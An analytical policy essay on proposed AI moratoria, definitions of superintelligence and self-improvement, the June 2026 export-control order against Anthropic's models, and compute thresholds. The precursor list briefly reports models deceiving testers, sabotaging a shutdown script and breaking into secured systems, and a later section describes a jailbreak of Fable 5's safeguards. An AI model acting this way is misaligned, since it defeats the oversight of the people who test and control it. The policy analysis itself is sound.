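Representative Ro Khanna, who also co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a narrower halt with more oversight. According to a summary he gave CNBC, reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Other frontier models could proceed under licence from a new agency, with independent auditors inside every leading laboratory. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring still described the bill as planned.

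| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | Sanders-Casar bill | Khanna's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence; training, changing or releasing models above 10^25 operations | Models that improve themselves or alter their own controls |
| Who has to stop | All AI laboratories, voluntarily at first | Not specified | Any person or company under US law | Developers under US law |
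| Until when | At least six months | Scientific consensus and public support | Never for superintelligence; otherwise until a new department has staff and rules | Federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

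### What ends a moratorium

With a fixed date, as in the 2023 letter, everyone knows when work can resume. But the date is not tied to the danger, and a developer can wait for it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public supports it, but it doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. A law would have to assign those decisions, perhaps by asking the National Academies of Sciences for a formal report. Even then, a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban going indefinitely, which some signatories would probably welcome.

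Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause ends when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Few federal agencies fill every post, so a court might have to decide what "fully staffed" means. A president who opposed the pause could also end it early by appointing people who would quickly write weak rules, because the rules don't have to make anyone safer for the pause to end.

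After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them. The moratorium would then become an approval rule, and a department that approved releases slowly could prolong the halt in practice. Khanna's plan similarly keeps the activity illegal until an agency approves it.

In March 2026, Sanders proposed a different end condition in S. 4214, which would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public (U.S. Senate, 2026). Deadlock in Congress now leaves developers free, because 41 senators can block an AI law. Under S. 4214, 41 senators could instead keep the moratorium in force by blocking the law needed to end it.

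A better clause would combine a condition with an end date. For example, the halt could end when developers pass stated security tests, or after 12 months unless Congress votes to extend it. Developers would have a reason to work on passing the tests, and neither an idle agency nor a divided Senate could extend the pause by failing to act.

### A test for superintelligence

A ban on developing superintelligence has to identify the system before anyone finishes building it. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already changed their definition once. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New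 Federal Agency*, refers instead to systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

Leading models arguably already met the first definition. They translate dozens of languages, write working software and answer medical and legal examination questions better than most adults do. The second definition is harder to meet, but it doesn't specify which people to compare with the model. A current model might well outperform an average adult in most computer-based domains. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the more common and far stricter definition of a system that beats the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

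The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that AI ability does not lie on a single scale, so a very capable system may fail at something obvious, and excelling at one kind of task does not establish broad ability. Suppose a law bans systems that beat people on most tasks, and a model beats people on 55 of the 100 tasks officials test. Replacing ten of those 55 tasks with ten it does badly would lower its score to 45 and make it legal.

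The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists helping to design weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Crowell & Moring list three more abilities, which the firm treats as part of the definition of superintelligence itself. Current models already show several of the six:

- Speeding up AI research: yes. By August 2026 one developer's model led 26 percent of its internal research and development tasks, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*.
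- Getting into secured systems without permission: yes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all done so, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts.
- Deceiving humans: yes, in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in the July test, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
- Continuing to run when a human tries to shut them down: partly. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script in a test. That is much easier than surviving when the developer switches off the servers.
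- Modifying their own functions: it depends on the meaning. Agents already rewrite their own notes and tools, but changing their own parameters without permission would be far more serious.
- Helping to design weapons: uncertain. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to a model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

If one of these abilities is enough, the ban covers the leading models now on sale. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and weaker ones would fall outside the ban. But the department could order a potentially dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and the best-known products would be obvious candidates.

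Raus (2026) objects in the opinion piece *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and that a ban would stop AI from improving altogether. The bill would supply a legal definition, but nobody could measure whether a system met it. The second objection is too strong, because smaller models could still improve during the pause and work on larger ones could resume afterwards with approval. But if the department applied the precursor list literally, Raus would be close to right about the leading models.

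Vague wording matters more in a criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because people could not tell what it covered. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could make the same complaint about the phrase "most domains". S. 2938, the compulsory testing bill, also defines superintelligence, partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. The vagueness does less harm there because the bill punishes developers for refusing to take part in testing, not for building the system.

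Precursors are still the most promising approach because officials can test for a lesser ability that appears before the forbidden one. But each precursor needs a measurable threshold. For instance, the department could halt a training run when a partly trained model completes half of a secret set of month-long research projects without help, rather than ban any ability to speed up research. Lawmakers who want to ban only future systems would have to set these thresholds above what current models can do.

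### When a tool becomes a researcher

Casar said the Sanders-Casar bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes this as asking an AI to create a better AI, then asking that one to create its own successor, and so on. The article also gives Anthropic's definition, an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

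Khanna describes recursive self-improvement as "AI that can train itself" and says nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. But National Law Review reports that industry leaders believe it has begun to emerge. Both can be right, because no developer has announced a model that creates its successor without people, but developers already use models to write training code, generate practice problems and grade answers.

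The difficulty is deciding where along this range the ban begins. Consider five ways of working:

1. A researcher writes code, and the model completes the lines.
2. The researcher designs an experiment, and the model runs it.
3. The model proposes and runs experiments, and the researcher chooses among the results.
4. The model runs the whole project, and the researcher reads a summary.
5. The model designs, trains and puts into use its successor without anyone checking.

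A ban on AI that speeds up AI research would cover all five. A ban based on Anthropic's definition would cover only the last, and a developer could avoid it by having one employee sign a form. The share of code that AI writes is also not enough to decide what a ban should cover, because a company where AI writes 80 percent of the code and people check all of it may have more control than one where AI writes half and nobody checks.

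The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act suggests a better measure, the amount of AI-driven development work that developers complete without human review. Federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate this amount, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Under the bill, evaluators would only collect information, but Congress could later use the same measure to set a limit.

A limit based on human review would need rules about how the review is done. Suppose agents propose 5,000 changes a day to a training system and 50 employees review them. Each employee would have less than five minutes per change in an eight-hour day. The company could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every change, even though nobody could have understood most of them. The rule might have to limit how many changes one person can approve in a day and require the company to record why each change was approved.

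Banning a particular use of AI is easier than defining a kind of system to ban. Anthropic's 14-day rule bans a use. An auditor could check which model had access to which research project without deciding whether the model counted as an autonomous researcher. Because the rule exempts safety work, projects that improve both safety and capability would be harder to judge.

### What builds up during a pause

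Opponents of a pause argue that it may delay AI very little and make eventual progress more sudden. Chip factories would keep running and researchers would keep developing ideas during the pause. When it ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and ideas in one very large training run. People in AI policy call this accumulation an overhang.

In an illustrative example, a developer starts a training run every January and July, using all its chips. Its chip supply doubles every six months, and better methods double the effective computing it gets from each chip every 12 months. Together these double its total effective computing every four months, so each new model uses about 2.8 times as much as the one before. A pause then cancels the January run, and training resumes in July.

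| During the six-month pause | Effective computing of the July model, compared with the last model before the pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods advance as usual | 8 times | None |
| Chips advance as usual, methods stand still | 5.7 times | 2 months |
| Chips advance half as fast, methods stand still | 4 times | 4 months |
| Both stand still | 2.8 times | 6 months |

In the first case, the pause removes one model, and the July model is the same one the developer would have built anyway. The world then gets two steps of progress at once. A jump that large is dangerous in itself, because a single training run could skip past the precursor abilities that were supposed to give warning.

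A real six-month pause would probably fall between the first two cases. Developers order chips long in advance and can use them to serve customers during the pause. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, they could also keep testing new methods on models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, although some methods can be shown to work only at full size. If the pause had no known end, investors would presumably buy fewer chips, and the delay would grow.

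Supporters can also design a pause to prevent the build-up of chips. S. 4214 would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres, so most new chips would have no data centre to run in. Another method is to end the pause in steps. If the law limited the July run to 2.8 times the computing used for the last model, and allowed one further step of that size every six months, developers would stay six months behind their old schedule even if they had stockpiled chips. The limit would also have to count gains from better methods, and the more chips sat idle, the more reason their owners would have to lobby against it.

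The effect also depends on when the pause happens. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers suggesting that automating their work could speed up progress by a factor of two to 20. At those rates, six months of development would achieve what now takes between one and ten years, so a pause then could postpone far more than one in 2023 would have. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research told Transformer that this is when "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". Unlike a ban on large training runs, a ban on AI-led research would also slow the accumulation of new methods.

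Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI is "deluded or selling something". Legislators therefore cannot know in advance when a six-month pause should start. A pause that begins when tests show that an AI has reached a stated level of research ability would require good tests but no forecast.

### What the time would buy

Isidore (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark want the option of a slowdown so that researchers can understand the possible harms and build ways for people to intervene. Clark asked how people could keep control over "fleets of scientists" much larger and faster than any before. Sanders and Casar want time to set up a regulator and seek agreements with other countries.

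These aims need very different amounts of time. Six months is ample for fixing known security flaws, since OpenAI's autumn repairs took 11 days. It is tight for a regulator, because federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule. It may be useless for superintelligence, because nobody knows how long it would take to learn how to control a system cleverer than its makers, or whether anyone can.

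Sceptics add that safety researchers need advanced models to study. The Sanders-Casar pause could hinder their work, because they often test whether retraining a model removes its bad behaviour. If the ban on fine-tuning has no research exception, they could still observe large models during the pause but could not retrain them. Supporters could reply that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, and that when a new model arrives every few months, they never have time to understand the last one.

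Raus would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and help businesses get AI tools for defence. Both measures can start at once, but neither addresses harm too large for the responsible company to pay for. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology. This is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against a pause, which requires less technical judgement from Congress than almost any other measure.

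Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but warns against letting one cabinet department decide which systems may proceed, partly because politicians could abuse that power. A pause that expires on a fixed date gives officials little power to abuse. The Sanders-Casar department would have much more, because its rules would end the pause and it would then decide which company could release a model first.

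## Two government interventions in June 2026

The Trump administration has already decided who could use new models, without a new department or law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

### The order to Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the Mythos line too good at hacking for general release, so it gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, went on sale on 9 June and passed requests about hacking or biology to an older model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

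Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic later told officials that it had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 they had approved. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

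On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

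Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well.

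The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute, so it is hard to know whether a more cooperative company would have avoided the order.

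### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls exist mainly to keep weapons, advanced chips and technical secrets from foreign militaries. Commerce can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular export by sending an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

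The first provision fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such broad coverage, although it accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis.

Commerce also had to treat using a model as exporting it, even though users receive the model's answers and never its weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

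Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce could reply that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because a foreign developer can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

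Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether it was lawful. Such orders are also harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies. Challengers generally have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it judged the evidence badly.

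Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor substitute for a power to suspend a model. A developer that checked nationality could have complied with the order and kept selling to Americans, including criminals. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they may not cover an open-weight model once it is published.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order until 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

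By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Some of the burden of satisfying the government therefore fell on programmers and people using the model to secure their own systems.

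Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which The Indian Express (2026) quoted, recorded that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Frenkel and Swanson reported that Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. DW described this as a power to reimpose the restrictions. Since "circumstances" could mean almost anything, Anthropic could sell its models again but had no firm assurance that it could keep doing so.

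Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future model releases may matter most. The company made it while it needed a licence to sell its best models to foreigners, and within four weeks of Trump signing an order that disclaimed any power to require licences.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the order against Anthropic. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The request became public on 25 June. Axios' source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, which the source said had "Mythos-like" capability.

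OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June. It sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The model was available to businesses and programmers on the list, but not to ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". CNA reported that Sam Altman did not oppose extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

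After more tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right in the narrow sense that no law required OpenAI to wait. But Lutnick had said on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that did not withdraw a model when asked. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer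 that hears this will probably not feel free to refuse a request to wait.

The hold on GPT-5.6 limited who could buy the model but did not stop OpenAI from using it in internal tests. One such test led to the Hugging Face break-in two days after the public launch.

### Unequal treatment

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Order, with civil and criminal penalties | Request, with no stated penalty |
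| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Talks over several weeks |
| Customers with access | None at first, then approved US organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group known to the government |
| Length | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |
| Official reasons | National security, without details | No published findings |
| Way to contest it | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Refuse and risk an order |

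Officials attribute the difference to capability and conduct. They say that any model at the level of Mythos has to go through the government, and that OpenAI cooperated before its launch while Anthropic dismissed a warning after its own. The hold on GPT-5.6 supports the capability explanation, because Altman was on much better terms with the administration than Amodei and still had to wait.

Anthropic received the order even though it had cooperated before release. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of tests on the safeguards by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. A White House official told Axios that the order had nothing to do with the dispute.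 Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests that concern about Chinese access to Mythos may have been another motive, though Anthropic says officials did not raise it in these talks.

Two cases are too few to choose between these explanations. The government treated the companies differently, but the evidence does not show that it did so out of hostility to Anthropic.

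### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic's main complaint was that the government had singled out Fable 5 for something its rivals' models could also do. It said on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later reported that in further tests of its own, three less capable models (Anthropic's Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

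Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and there is little independent support for it. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. But Anthropic had given her the report, and she did not test GPT-5.5 herself. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also called the capabilities "not cutting-edge", based partly on Anthropic's tests. No independent laboratory appears to have published a comparison.

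The government has published even less. According to the press report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), the NSA told the White House that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he did not release the evaluation. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testers agreed its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old ones justified an emergency order.

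Even if Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, that does not settle whether the order was justified. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 produced after the bypass with what other models produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that view, the danger was that the same bypass might next expose abilities in Fable 5 that GPT-5.5 lacked. The useful test would be to try Amazon's technique on attacks that Mythos 5 can carry out and GPT-5.5 cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the government has published no result showing otherwise.

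The dispute was partly about which features of a jailbreak matter. Anthropic has since started drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on how easily others can find it, since the researchers reportedly only had to rephrase a question.

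### Whether rivals gained

There appears to be no public evidence that a rival gained customers or time from either hold. In mid-June Fortune (2026) speculated that foreign customers might drift towards models from their own countries. Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two revenue figures about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. It also expresses doubt that customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

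The gains were probably small. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. OpenAI could not offer the public its own new flagship until eight days after Fable 5 returned. On Gan's illustrative figures, finishing 19 days behind two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize by only about one percentage point, and the order delayed sales more than research. But a longer suspension, or one that came while a rival was launching a comparable model, could have harmed Anthropic far more.

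### What each side concluded

For the administration, the June interventions showed that existing law was enough to act quickly. Anthropic's models were offline nine hours after the first demand and about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. Much of that speed came from leaving out checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. Asked about more rules, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

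The developers wanted a more predictable process. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets clear procedures and applies equally to every frontier developer. OpenAI called for a "repeatable process". Christopher Padilla, who worked on export controls in the George W. Bush administration, told CyberScoop that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had thought President Biden's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

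On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether officials had given the company a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires.

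The lack of a common standard also affects the race between developers. One person told Axios that a "de-facto licensing regime" had emerged in June and that companies would not dare to cross the White House. That fear may make a developer more careful about its own release, but it gives the developer no reason to expect that a rival with an equally dangerous model will also have to wait.

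## Which developers and models a rule reaches

A statute must cover all developers of equally dangerous models if each is to trust that its rivals will have to wait too. If it leaves some out, the result is the one-firm case in the two-developer game, where the developer under the rule holds back and its competitor takes most of the gain. Legislators therefore have to decide how to recognise a dangerous model, or the company behind it, usually before anyone has tested the model.

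According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, but they agree much less about how to define that category.

### Four ways to draw the line

| Measure | When officials can apply it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Efficient models, and small models derived from large ones |
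| Revenue | At any time, from company accounts | Well-funded newcomers with nothing to sell, and free models |
| Spending on AI | At any time, from company accounts | Cheap models with dangerous abilities |
| Tested capability | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that computation is the most suitable measure for identifying models that need scrutiny, partly because it correlates with ability and risk. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) would use it as a filter that triggers a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that such thresholds are the best way to reduce the burden of regulation.

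The usual threshold of 10^26 operations has little scientific basis, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows models above it are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. The Biden administration chose it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

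Training computation also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Such models do better when they use more computation on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Caputo (2025) warns that rules built around ever-larger pretraining runs will work less well if developers stop relying on such runs.

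It is also unclear which computing should count toward the total. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with 4 × 10^25 operations each and keeps the best one. The rule applies if the discarded versions count, because the total is then 1.2 × 10^26, but not if only the 4 × 10^25 for the kept version counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded versions would let developers get around the rules. It also recommends counting the computing behind any larger "teacher" model whose answers a developer used for training. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, but its definition doesn't mention discarded versions or teacher models.

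Testing for dangerous abilities avoids these problems but creates others. A developer cannot know before training whether the rule will cover its model, and it has a reason not to test thoroughly afterwards. Experts also disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. Maldonado nonetheless wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

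The EU considers both computation and capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Using both measures is probably the most sensible arrangement for a review before release, because every developer above the computation threshold would have to test its model, but only those whose results warranted a delay would have to wait.

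### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by a combination of computation, revenue and spending. The financial figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting into separate companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, obey emergency orders |
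| Large | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Those that also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization |

The emergency power in section 8 applies to every frontier developer, but only very large ones must have a verifier. Commerce could therefore suspend a smaller developer's model, but it would depend on the developer's own reports because no verifier inside the company would have a duty to warn officials.

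A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to reach a higher tier. By April 2025, investors had put about $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, although it had no product. A company like that could spend $5 billion on dangerous research and stay in the lowest tier because it sold nothing.

Other proposals would treat the same company differently. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's policy framework from June covers developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the AI Kill Switch Act combines its $500 million revenue test with a test for computing costs over $100 million at current US cloud prices.

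Three hypothetical developers have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Their yearly figures have stayed the same for three years, and each earns all its revenue from its model.

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: no revenue, $2 billion spending | Lowest tier | Not covered | Covered | Covered, without the strictest rules |
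| Mid-sized: $600 million revenue, $300 million spending | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered | Covered, with the strictest rules |
| Giant: $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | Top tier | Covered | Covered | Covered, with the strictest rules |

Only Anthropic's "either/or" test places its full duties on all three. It is a better choice for catastrophic risk, because a start-up's model can escape, or a thief can steal it, even if the start-up has no customers.

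### A fixed threshold and falling costs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations needs a ninth as many two years later:

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

The new model does what the old one did but falls below the threshold of any rule that starts at 10^26. Based on the earlier figures for Nvidia's H100, about 2,200 chips could train it in just under five months. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost roughly $15 million, which many start-ups could afford.

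A threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance is a reasonable middle estimate but a very uncertain one. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and their co-authors estimated that this computation halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months. An ability that first took 10^27 operations would fall below the threshold after 17 months at the fastest rate, 27 months at the middle rate, and nearly four years at the slowest.

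That range understates the uncertainty. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, which may not indicate how well they hack. It also leaves out most gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the true rate was about fourfold a year. But Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in large models, so small developers may benefit less than average.

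A growing number of developers can afford to cross the threshold. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A legislature would have to raise the threshold to cover only the current leaders, or lower it to catch every model with a given dangerous ability.

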